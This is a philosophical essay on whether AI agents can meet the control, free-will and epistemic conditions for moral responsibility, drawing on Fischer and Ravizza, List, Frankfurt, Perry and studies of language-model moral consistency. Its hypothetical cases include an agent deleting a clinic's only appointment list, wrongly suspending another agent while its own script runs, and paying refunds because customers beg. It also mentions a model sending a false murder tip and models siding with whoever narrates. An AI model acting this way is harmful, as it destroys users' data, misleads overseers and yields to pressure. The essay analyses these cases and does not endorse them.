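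The one reason that A misses is a problem for the theory. Suppose the smoking heater is the variant A can't recognise, and a real customer writes in about one and A refuses. A's mechanism is moderately responsive, so it has guidance control of the refusal, but it can't recognise the only reason that matters. Blaming it seems unfair. Fischer and Ravizza could tighten the standard of receptivity, as some of their critics have suggested, or say that A fails the epistemic condition instead.

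Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so almost any of them would eventually pay a refund if asked often enough. A payment should therefore count as a reaction to a reason only if the reason made it more likely. If A also paid three in ten customers who had no excuse, its three payments would not be evidence of reactivity.

### What the mechanism is in a language model

Everything so far assumes that we know which mechanism to hold fixed. For the shop's agent, it might be the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the weights together with the shop's standing instructions, or all of this plus the tools that let the agent read orders and send money.

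The weights alone are a poor choice, because the same weights could run a generous refund agent, a strict one or a writer of detective stories. If the shop instructs its agent to refuse every late request, the weights might still count as responsive to reasons, because they would produce refunds under other instructions. That is like saying that a hypnotised man responds to reasons because he would if he were awake.

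*Consistency Is Not Validity (2026)* reports that a model reversed its verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral scenarios when researchers swapped the order of the options. Adding four carefully chosen worked examples to the prompt reduced the figure to 2.1%, with the same weights. Because the prompt can make this much difference, there may be no single answer to how responsive a set of weights is to reasons, but a model with a given prompt has a fairly definite pattern of responses that researchers can measure.

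The prompted model is therefore the best candidate for the mechanism, but its boundary is unclear because the shop's instructions and the customer's plea both reach the model as text. Although developers train models to give the shop's words more authority, a sentence such as "people in hospital deserve more time" could be part of the mechanism if the shop wrote it, or a reason presented to the mechanism if the customer did.

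Fischer and Ravizza define reacting as choosing in accordance with the reasons one recognises, so an agent that decides to pay has reacted even if the bank's software blocks the transfer. But an agent that can't open attachments can't recognise the reason contained in a doctor's letter. A tool that supplies information is therefore part of the mechanism when we judge receptivity.

The same goes for the false murder tip, which shows only what Claude Haiku 4.5 did with one page. To find out whether the model had guidance control when it sent the tip, researchers would have to run it with the same instructions and tools on altered pages. One page might include a warning that false tips delay investigations, and another a plea from the victim's family.

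### Sensitivity, recognition and adjustment

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities, which makes it easier to say where a system goes wrong. One is sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Another is recognition, the ability to treat such a feature as counting for or against an action. In her example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. Sensitivity lets him notice that the injury matters morally, and recognition lets him count it against the short route. Someone can have recognition without much sensitivity, like a man who knows that causing pain is wrong but can't read the pain in people's faces.

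The third capacity, adjustment, is the ability to change a decision to fit the reasons. Semler calls this "regulative control", which is confusing because Fischer uses the same term for access to alternatives. An agent with regulative control in Semler's sense would have decided differently if the reasons had been different, and Jones can meet that requirement even with Black watching him. Her concept is much closer to Fischer's guidance control. It is also more demanding than weak reactivity, because the agent must weigh competing reasons and let them guide what it does, which a single reaction in some remote scenario doesn't show.

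Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, see no barrier in principle to a machine's meeting the control condition. They imagine someone drowning. A person has no special detector for people who need help, but sees waving arms and hears shouting, and a machine can detect these too. On their account, a state R of the system detects a condition S only if R's presence changes the probability of S, so that

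P(S | R) ≠ P(S).

Even a smoke alarm meets this standard for fires. The moderate standard requires more, because the system has to respond correctly both to a swimmer who is waving to a friend and to one who is drowning quietly. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller allow that detecting a reason may involve being aware of it as a reason, and they treat that awareness as part of the epistemic condition.

Many tests of language models do not measure sensitivity. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise researchers for relying on prepackaged moral scenarios. In a short story about a promise and a drowning child, the writer has already selected the facts that matter. The refund agent, by contrast, has to find the hospital stay in a long complaint about the colour of the heater.

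### Relabelling the options

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. Press coverage of the paper described models that reversed their moral choices when only the labels on the options changed.

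In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg gave language models scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine, a project that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In one scenario, the car can either run over three elderly people who are crossing on a red light or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Oh and Demberg asked the models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" and asked again.

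The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 53% of its valid answers, roughly what guessing would produce. Mistral 7B changed 38%, Llama 3 8B 36%, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 20%. Oh and Demberg tried 16 formats in all, which varied features such as punctuation and order. The largest model gave the same answer in every format for only 12.6% of the scenarios, and Llama 2 did so for none.

They also found a flaw in the earlier study they were checking. It had usually listed the option that spared men as "Case 1", so a model that tended to answer "Case 1" seemed to prefer saving men.

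A label is not a reason to kill anyone, and answers that depended on one would make no sense even to an outsider who knew the model's values perfectly. Still, moderate responsiveness concerns sufficient reasons, and in a real dilemma there may be no sufficient reason to choose either side. A person who can't decide between the passengers and the pedestrians could reasonably toss a coin. Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence against responsiveness where one option is clearly better. Oh and Demberg found that when the options differed only in whether people or pets would die, Llama 3 8B failed to give the same answer to three versions of the prompt in about 56% of comparisons. The models were highly accurate across formats when the choice was between killing people and sparing them, with nobody else at risk. They could evidently follow the task, so it is more likely that they had trouble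 weighing one consideration against another.

Later results are better. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements on everyday conflicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial changes to a story reversed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is mostly noise, since verdicts changed 4% to 13% of the time even when the story stayed the same. But retelling the same conflict from another point of view reversed 24.3%. Van Nuenen didn't repeat the car experiment, and developers have since replaced all four models, so the 2025 figures can't be assumed to describe current models.

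*Do large language models rank moral values? (2026)* points out that human moral judgements also shift with the order and wording of the cases. If any such shift ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything. The moderate standard tolerates some irregularity. The newer models' reactions to superficial changes seem to fall within what it could tolerate, but Llama 2's do not.

### Is reactivity "all of a piece"?

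Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece". They argue that if a mechanism reacts to one incentive to do otherwise, it can react to any. Marcia would get up for a fire, so on their view she was able to get up for you. They don't extend this claim to receptivity, since someone might easily recognise some reasons and miss others.

Even in people, it is doubtful that responding to one kind of reason shows an ability to respond to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath (2015)* argues that psychopathy points to at least two systems for recognising reasons and at least two for reacting to them. If so, a psychopath might respond readily to the prospect of prison but hardly at all to a victim's pain, and the first response wouldn't show that he was capable of the second.

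Machine abilities are often uneven in this way. In about 38% of van Nuenen's dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under superficial changes but not when the point of view changed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training a model on its own moral arguments cut the reversals caused by reordering from 14.3% to 6.6%, but barely changed the model's tendency to side with whoever was telling the story (45.3% to 44.0%). Both studies measured verdicts, though, so they are better evidence about receptivity than about reactivity.

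*Crocodile Tears*, a study by Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu described by Harvard's Ash Center, bears more directly on reactivity. The researchers gave Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models dilemmas in which either option meant sacrificing something morally important. The models acknowledged the moral complexity, but in nearly 87% of trials they all chose the same option, usually the one that favoured worker safety. The researchers see this as a gap between what the models express and what they do. That may be right, but a person who sincerely regrets the harm to the environment might also choose worker safety every time. A better test would be to steadily increase the environmental harm and see whether the models' choice ever changed.

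Reactivity may be more divided in machines than in people. When Marcia gets up for a fire, she uses the same legs, and perhaps the same willpower, that she would have needed to go to the airport. A trained network may have nothing that corresponds to willpower. Training could lead an agent to give refunds for the shop's mistakes but not for illness, even if it described both as good reasons to pay. That agent would meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard because it reacts to the shop's mistakes. For machines, it would be safer to require a pattern in reactivity as well, and to test moral reasons separately from other reasons.

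### Persuading an algorithm

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms respond to reasons. She says you can program an algorithm but can't persuade it. In her view, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping does so because it is following an instruction, not because the person's arms ache. An algorithm that finds poor and anxious people for expensive, low-quality colleges to recruit can't, she argues, wonder whether this is wrong and look for more ethical work, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist after thinking about the consequences of its actions.

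The recruiting algorithm takes in postcodes and search histories and has no way of receiving an argument. It is much less obvious that the refund agent cannot respond to one. Suppose the agent refuses a refund, the customer replies that the shop's own email gave her until Friday, and the agent checks the email, confirms the deadline and pays. Its decision has changed, although nobody has changed its weights or its instructions.

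Véliz could answer that the customer has changed only the agent's view of one refund. In her account, no reason could convince an algorithm to change the goal people gave it. Models do sometimes object to a task, as Llama 2 did in Oh and Demberg's experiment when it declined to choose because both options involved people's deaths. Oh and Demberg tried to suppress these refusals by telling it never to start a response with "I". When they also lettered the options, every valid answer it gave was "(B)", so concern about the deaths can't have been guiding those choices. But Llama 2 is a weak early model, and Véliz's demand may be too high. Plenty of responsible adults have never changed their basic goals because of an argument, and the moderate standard doesn't require them to.

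Véliz also expects machines to rely on proxies for moral reasons. A program that avoided making people cry, as a stand-in for avoiding suffering, would refuse to vaccinate a child. Programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but another unforeseen case would turn up. This is a strong objection to hand-written rules. A trained model may rely on proxies too, but people can test it on unfamiliar cases and see whether an explanation corrects it. Both points rest on her view that a reason has to matter to the agent, which she thinks requires feeling. If she is right, responsive behaviour would never be enough, but the machine would then lack consciousness rather than control.

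A system can change course after hearing an argument without being persuaded by it. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* often sided with whichever party was narrating, which suggests that it was giving way to the speaker. Véliz contrasts programming with persuasion, but people can also push a pliable system into a new answer without giving it a good reason. The test is to keep the customer's message the same and change the facts. Suppose the shop's email actually gave the correct deadline, and she is misquoting it. If the agent checks the email and refuses to pay, it was responding to her reason in the first case. If it pays her anyway, it was probably responding only to her insistence.

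## Free choice and self-endorsement in a programmed system

A refund agent that checks the shop's email before it pays is responding to a reason, but given its program and the customer's message, it may not have been free to refuse. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility doesn't depend on that freedom. Christian List thinks it does, and argues that a machine could have real alternatives even if its program allowed only one result. Harry Frankfurt instead based freedom on whether an agent wants to be moved by the desires that actually move it.

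### List's three conditions

List treats his three conditions for free will (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) as both necessary and jointly sufficient. An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets all three, while someone who signs it under a compulsion does not. Sceptics often also require the power to override the laws of nature and control over everything that shaped one's character, but List leaves these out because no human being has either.

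The second condition puts List at odds with Frankfurt. Philosophers who think freedom doesn't need alternatives often cite Martin Luther, whose refusal to renounce his criticism of the Church seems free even though he supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his values.

A compatibilist might say that Luther could have recanted because he would have succeeded if he had tried. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejects this test as too easy to pass, since even a man whose obsession made him unable to try anything else would pass it. List requires the alternative to be unconditionally possible, which a deterministic program seems to rule out.

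### Four physical states, two options

His solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose the refund agent's hardware has four possible states, and each leads to exactly one next state. The shop's staff know nothing about these states and say only that the agent is holding a customer's money or has paid it back. States 1 and 2 count as holding the money, and states 3 and 4 count as having paid it back.

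| Physical state now | Agent-level state now | Physical state next | Agent-level state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding | 1 | Holding |
| 2 | Holding | 3 | Paid |
| 3 | Paid | 4 | Paid |
| 4 | Paid | 4 | Paid |

Each physical state has at most one successor. At the level of agency, "holding" covers both state 1 and state 2, which have different successors, so the agent can either keep the money or pay.

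List makes this precise with histories, which are complete sequences of states over time. A system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some time t agree for ever:

if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′,

where h_t is the part of history h up to t. If the agent starts out holding the money, its physical history is either 1, 1, 1, … or 2, 3, 4, …. These differ from the start, so they never branch. The matching agent-level histories are "holding, holding, holding, …" and "holding, paid, paid, …", which agree at first and then split. The same machine is therefore deterministic at one level and indeterministic at the other.

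The agent's freedom doesn't last, because it has so few states. Once it has held the money for one more step, it must be in state 1, and it will hold the money forever. A system with billions of physical states could keep reaching new points where more than one action is possible.

According to List, the fork isn't only in the staff's ignorance, even if an engineer who could see the hardware would know what was coming, because "can" always means "can, in view of something". We can fly to Paris in view of the timetable, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. When we say that Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, and we aren't holding fixed the position of every particle in his body. List adds that beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people conclude that they are unreal.

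A harder problem is that the table would apply equally to a tossed coin. The description "spinning in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the coin's physical state already determines the result, yet the coin isn't choosing. List considers a similar objection, that on his view an action might be a mere fluke. He replies that several actions can be possible for an agent when only one of them is rational for it. Luther could have recanted, but only refusing fitted his convictions. A coin has no convictions, so having more than one possible outcome matters only in a system that meets the other two conditions.

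Some philosophers think the argument fails even for people. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the foundations of the problem of free will*, accept that List's model is consistent but deny that it is a satisfactory form of compatibilism. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List must accept, and concludes that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency.

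Machines also make List's account harder to believe, because we can rerun them. An engineer who saves a model's weights, prompt and random seed can normally reproduce a refund decision, which nobody can do with Brutus's decision. But reproducing the decision doesn't explain it, and the engineer might still have to say that the agent issued the refund because it believed the customer had been in hospital. List's argument rests on explanations of that kind.

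### Causal control

List's third condition rests on the idea of a difference-making cause. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have the state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

His example is a committee member who raises his arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, the member wouldn't raise his arm, and with it he would raise his arm on similar occasions too. The exact state of his brain is a worse candidate for the cause. If a few neurons had fired slightly differently, he wouldn't have been in that exact state, but he would still have had the intention and raised his arm.

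Engineers could run both tests on the refund agent by finding the internal state that carries the information about the hospital stay. They would remove that state and check whether the refund stopped, then add it to similar cases and check whether the agent issued a refund. If the payment depended on an incidental formatting detail instead, the agent would lack causal control of it, even if its written explanation was sensible.

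List doesn't want the conditions to cover everything that optimises. One can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it thinks best, or a thermostat as wanting the room warmer, but a mechanical description works equally well and is arguably simpler. He would attribute free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, so a chess program would not gain free will by becoming too complicated to follow, or lose it when somebody worked out how it ran. Better tools for looking inside models could then show that we had been wrong about whether they had free will.

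### Do some agents already have free will?

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applied these conditions to agents built on language models in 2025 and concluded that the agents meet them. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he studied Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict what they do, and he thinks this applies broadly to current agents of this type.

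Martela calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from "physical" free will. List dislikes the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate, when in his view free will is not a physical property. He is also more cautious than Martela about existing systems. He offers a way to decide whether a system has free will but doesn't claim that any current one does.

His caution seems right. His test requires someone to try explaining Voyager's behaviour without mentioning goals or choices, and to find that explanation clearly worse than one that mentions them. The drone can't provide this evidence, because a fictional machine behaves however its inventor decides.

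The philosopher Sven Nyholm has a different doubt, because most AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. He prefers to treat what they do as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year but real when it wakes.

Even if Martela is right, it doesn't follow that Voyager is responsible for anything. He and List agree that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List thinks great apes probably have free will, but people don't hold them morally responsible for what they do.

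### Random sampling

Some people look for a machine's freedom in its randomness. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the "temperature", a number set by the operator. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the refund agent has two options, "pay" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 it pays about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it pays about 88% of the time, and at 2 about 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, it always pays.

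The same request can therefore end in a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. This variation is not freedom, though it looks a little like having options. If it were, the shop could make its agent freer by raising the temperature, and at a high enough setting the agent would produce gibberish. Keshet argues that randomness makes an outcome indeterminate without making anyone its author. List (2023) makes the same point about people in *Agential possibilities*. If a random event in someone's brain tips her towards coffee instead of tea, the outcome is due to luck rather than her control.

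List's second counterfactual explains what goes wrong. If the agent has the same beliefs and goals on both days and a random draw decides whether it pays, then those beliefs and goals didn't make the difference. List also doesn't think a free agent has to be hard to predict. His friends know he will order a soft drink because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it.

Keshet goes further and denies that language models choose at all, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers. These models pick an answer because it is likely, is consistent with the others, or scores well on some outside measure, which he considers statistical selection rather than the weighing of reasons. His point about sampling can't establish that models don't choose, because sampling happens only after the network has computed the scores. If the agent chooses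 anything, it does so in that computation. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) set the temperature to zero when testing language models, to keep chance out of their decisions. A critic of those models has to show that the computation itself isn't a choice, and Keshet's case for that rests on his claim that the model's states have no meaning for it.

### Frankfurt's wanton

List accepts that having alternatives may not be enough for freedom, and that a free agent may also have to endorse what it does, as Luther did. Frankfurt had already based a theory of freedom on endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

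A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but does not want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but not what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

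Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he put young children and nonhuman animals in this class. A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails.

Frankfurt compared two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win, which is a second-order volition. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The other is a wanton, who, as the political theorist Rostbøll explains, doesn't care which desire moves him. Neither has free will in Frankfurt's sense. Course notes from Pomona College quote him as locating it in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". The unwilling addict can't do this, and the wanton has no such volitions.

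Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving. The philosopher Scanlon explains that on Frankfurt's view this man acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on. On this view, a machine might be responsible without having free will if it endorsed what moved it.

A software agent that processes refunds could plan well, recover from errors and reach its goals while still being what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent with no preference about what moves it to act.

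### HAL and Deep Blue

Dennett's *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997; republished by MIT Press in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*) discusses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that kills most of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett defends his requirement that a responsible agent have higher-order states, including desires about its desires and beliefs about its beliefs.

Dennett contrasts HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He credits Deep Blue with the win because it, rather than its designers, found the moves. Deep Blue even monitors itself in a small way, since it never searches the same line of play twice, but its designers built this in as a fixed policy. It can't notice a weakness in its own style, criticise it and decide to play differently. HAL appears to do something like this when it says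 it can't shake a suspicion about the mission.

Dennett thinks that higher-order states also make deceit possible, and that a being can be sincere only if it could also be insincere. When HAL tells an astronaut that it is still enthusiastic about the mission, for example, it could be sincere or it could be trying a desperate ploy.

Dennett's requirement is looser than Frankfurt's. He introduces higher-order states partly to manage time and attention, so that a system can catch its own wasteful habits. A wanton could have many such states. It might notice that it keeps checking the same email and stop so that it can issue a refund sooner, without ever caring whether it ought to want what it wants.

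### Revising a draft against written principles

Suppose the refund agent drafts a reply telling a customer that she has no right to her money. Before the reply goes out, the shop's software shows the agent its draft alongside a list of principles, including "Do not mislead customers about their rights". The agent spots the conflict and rewrites the reply.

This may be only one more first-order constraint, though it looks like self-criticism, because the principle is about what the agent tells customers. A person's desire not to mislead customers is also first-order, because it is about her conduct. A second-order volition would have to be about what moves the agent to act.

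To tell the two apart, we need a case where the agent produces the right output from the wrong motive. Suppose a customer deserves her refund, but the agent pays because she begged, and would have paid an undeserving customer who begged as hard. We would miss the problem if we checked only the outputs. An agent that wanted not to be moved by begging would think it had been lucky to make the right payment, and next time it might look at the order record before reading the customer's message. An unwilling addict does much the same when he walks home by a route that avoids his dealer.

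The shop could write "Do not let begging sway you" into the agent's principles. A functionalist should still credit the agent with a second-order volition if the resulting state also kept it from being swayed in cases the principle doesn't mention, such as flattery or threats. The agent wouldn't deserve that credit if it only added a line to its replies saying that nobody had swayed it. Whether it matters that the shop put the state there is a question about implanted values.

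Developers can also train a model on its own corrected drafts, which changes its later behavior but doesn't show that the model wanted to change. A smoker who asks a clinic to rid him of his craving has a second-order desire (a desire about his own desires), but doctors who treat a smoker without asking him may be changing someone who has no such desire.

Porter holds that a model that reconsiders a moral decision and corrects an inconsistency is evaluating itself, and shows a degree of compatibilist free will. Porter predicted that models would change their judgements when the experimenter asked them to reflect or added facts such as a personal relationship, and reports that they did. But a model that gave way whenever anyone asked it to think again would also change its judgements. Porter also describes the models as feeling psychological discomfort at their inconsistencies, but a revised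 answer can't show that they feel it.

### The regress

On Frankfurt's theory, a first-order desire is truly mine only when I endorse it with a second-order one. A well-known difficulty is explaining what makes the second-order desire mine. Endorsing it with a third-order desire raises the same question, so the series either never ends or stops at an arbitrary point. Gary Watson pressed the objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

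An engineer could build the regress into a machine. The shop could add a second reviewer to check the first reviewer's principles, and a third to check the second's. Each might improve the replies, but it is hard to see why adding more reviewers would turn checking into self-endorsement.

Frankfurt's first reply was that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no question about higher-order desires remains. This sounds like a refusal to answer. He later compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures, checks it and sees no reason to expect a different result can stop there without being arbitrary. Scanlon describes the same change in Frankfurt's later papers, where what counts is identifying wholeheartedly with some elements of one's mind and not others. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) explains wholeheartedness as satisfaction, which means having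 no restless wish to change how one is. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it needs no endorsement from a higher-order desire.

Watson rejected the hierarchy of desires. He thought a person's own standpoint consists of her values, or judgements about what is worth doing, and that these differ in kind from wants. On his view, an agent that judged honesty to be worth more than a quick sale wouldn't also need desires about its desires. Critics would then ask whether an artificial agent had really made that judgement or only produced a sentence stating it.

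Satisfaction is the better answer to the regress, but a machine could achieve it too easily. A thermostat, for example, has no wish to change its settings. Frankfurt anticipated something like this and required satisfaction to come from a person's understanding of his own state of mind, so failing to think about it wouldn't count. A model that reports being content with its principles might meet that standard, or it might be incapable of discontent. One test would be to show the model that its principles had led it to cheat a customer and see whether it questioned them unprompted.

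## Awareness of one's own actions

A model that learns that a customer was cheated has no reason to question its own principles unless it realises that it did the cheating. This knowledge is part of the epistemic condition for responsibility, which has four parts. Suppose an AI agent frees up space on a company's shared drive by deleting a folder that contains the only copy of a clinic's appointment list. The agent may be to blame only if it knows what it is doing, what is likely to follow, why that matters morally, and what it could do instead.

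Philosophers dispute some of these requirements. Carolina Sartorio, for example, argues that someone who knows she has no alternative can still be to blame, as long as this knowledge plays no part in her decision. The first two parts concern plainer facts about the act and its results, while the third, moral significance, raises the separate problem of moral understanding.

### Acts and consequences

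An act can be intentional under one description and not under another, so the agent has to know its act under the right description. The drive agent might know that it is running a command that clears old files, but not that the command will delete the clinic's folder.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely an agent has to foresee the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require the agent to believe that exactly the kind of event that occurred could result, while others require only a general belief that someone could get hurt. The drive agent would have to foresee that patients might miss appointments on the strict view, but only that someone might lose something important on the looser one. The looser view is more plausible, because a man who drops bricks from a bridge is no less to blame for breaking someone's arm if he expected only to break a windscreen.

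The agent also doesn't have to be thinking about the relevant facts when it acts. A babysitter who forgets that a child has an allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though the allergy never crossed his mind. Neil Levy proposes that the agent must be able to retrieve the information easily in response to a wide range of cues, and that the information must be guiding its behaviour. If someone told the drive agent hours ago that the clinic keeps no backups, that sentence may still be in the text the agent is processing, but this isn't enough on Levy's standard. The agent should recall the warning when it sees the clinic's name, and the warning should affect what it deletes.

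### Looking for the barrier

Having found no barrier to machine responsibility in the control condition, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller look for one in the epistemic condition.

Awareness requires beliefs, and they define beliefs by function, so a machine could have them. They reject Searle's view that a machine's states have only the meaning given to them by the people who made it. They prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which a system represents something when it uses an internal state's correlation with the world to do what learning or selection has shaped it to do. They also argue that the relevant kind of consciousness is access consciousness, which machines can have too.

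They then consider what the agent has to be aware of. Trading systems already compare the predicted results of different trades, so awareness of consequences and alternatives seems to pose no difficulty. They think a machine could represent moral significance with a function that assigns "right" or "wrong" to each combination of act and circumstances. This account of moral understanding is too simple. The trading example also has a gap, because a system can predict its profits accurately without representing that a trade has ruined a client's retirement. But this gap comes from what the system's developers trained it to predict, and they could train it to predict more.

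That leaves awareness of the act as one's own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine an epidemic in which a test substance changes the colour of infected people's noses. Marta believes that infected people should stay at home. She takes the substance and looks in the mirror, but the light in her room hides the change, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she has a true belief about what Marta is doing but still doesn't know that she herself is doing it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that she isn't responsible for going out infected.

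### The trail of sugar

It is hard to imagine Marta failing to recognise her own name. Perry gives a more natural example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry circled the counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper and stopped to rearrange the sack in his cart.

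Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he formed a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess." The belief "John Perry is making a mess" doesn't explain why he stopped, unless he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". Any other name or description has the same problem. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, Perry might have seen his own reflection, thought "He is making a mess", and sped up to catch the man he saw.

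Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess. Shoppers who would each say "I am making a mess" have beliefs about different people, but they are all in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own cart. Philosophers call this first-person, or *de se*, representation.

Now suppose the drive agent has set up a clean-up script that runs every hour, and the clinic's files keep disappearing. The agent searches a log and finds the line "the agent deleted the file". Because several agents use the drive, it reports a faulty agent to the administrator and suspends another agent's access, while its own script continues to delete files. Like Perry with the mirrors, the agent has a true belief about itself but doesn't realize that the belief is about itself.

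A more precise log wouldn't necessarily help, because the line "agent-7 deleted the file" is useful only if the agent knows that it is agent-7. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate this with the robots C3PO and R2D2. Both know every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking, but neither can deduce from these facts which robot it is.

The company could write "You are agent-7" into the agent's instructions. Engineers should then check what the agent does next to see whether this worked. If it looks through its own scripts and stops the right one, it has the kind of state that Perry describes. If it writes "I'm sorry, I deleted the file" but lets the script run, it has produced the right sentence without having that state.

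Recognising one's act in a log is also different from knowing about it at the time. A driver who deliberately runs someone over and then loses his memory still knew what he was doing when he did it. Similarly, an agent that fails to recognise an old log entry may have been fully aware of the deletion when it gave the command. The drive agent's ignorance does matter, because the script is still running.

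### Whether "I" requires consciousness

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller suspect that people resist blaming machines because they assume that first-person representation requires consciousness. The robot example encourages this assumption, because a person who had all of C3PO's information and her own experience would have no trouble knowing who she was. But Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that this doesn't prove experience is necessary.

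Some philosophers, such as François Recanati and Christopher Peacocke, explain first-person representation by appealing to consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller object that this explains one mystery by a greater one. In earlier work, Sebastián instead based first-person representation on self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their own survival. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself, but they don't claim to have settled which theory is right. They therefore conclude that whether machines can be responsible depends on what first-person representation turns out to be.

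Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that if Cappelen and Dever are right, the common reluctance to blame machines is probably unjustified. Perry disagrees with Cappelen and Dever, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he still maintained that some uses of words like "I" are essential in his sense.

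Machines have a better chance of qualifying under Perry's account than under the consciousness theories, because Perry identifies the crucial state by what it leads the believer to do. His account also makes self-maintenance seem too strong a requirement, because the drive agent could find and stop its own script without doing anything to preserve itself.

### Do models recognise what they wrote?

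*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were the AI assistant, the user and the system, in varying order. A model that always chose "the AI assistant" would be right about all its own messages, so the test also measured how often models chose that answer for messages from the user or the system. To pass, a model had to choose it for its own messages at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than for the user's or the system's. Seven models passed.

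In an earlier, harder test, *Know Thyself?* (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each. Each model then judged whether it had written a given text, and in a second task it picked the author from a list of all ten. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the models rarely did better than chance, though other studies have found that models have some ability to recognise their own writing.

Poor results on the second kind of test are weak evidence against awareness of action. A student who fails to pick out her own essay from a pile of anonymous ones still knew what she was doing when she wrote it. The question about the previous message tests something closer to what responsibility requires, and most of the models failed that too.

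Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a bell suggests a better test. A man who is asked why he is ringing it replies, "Good heavens! I didn't know I was ringing it," so he wasn't ringing it intentionally. Researchers can create a similar situation by inserting words into a model's reply that the model didn't choose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can distinguish these words from ones they intended by checking whether the text fits their earlier internal states. This is some evidence that models know from the inside what they are doing, but it covers only the words they produce. An agent that deletes files also has to know what its commands do.

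### Which entity is the agent?

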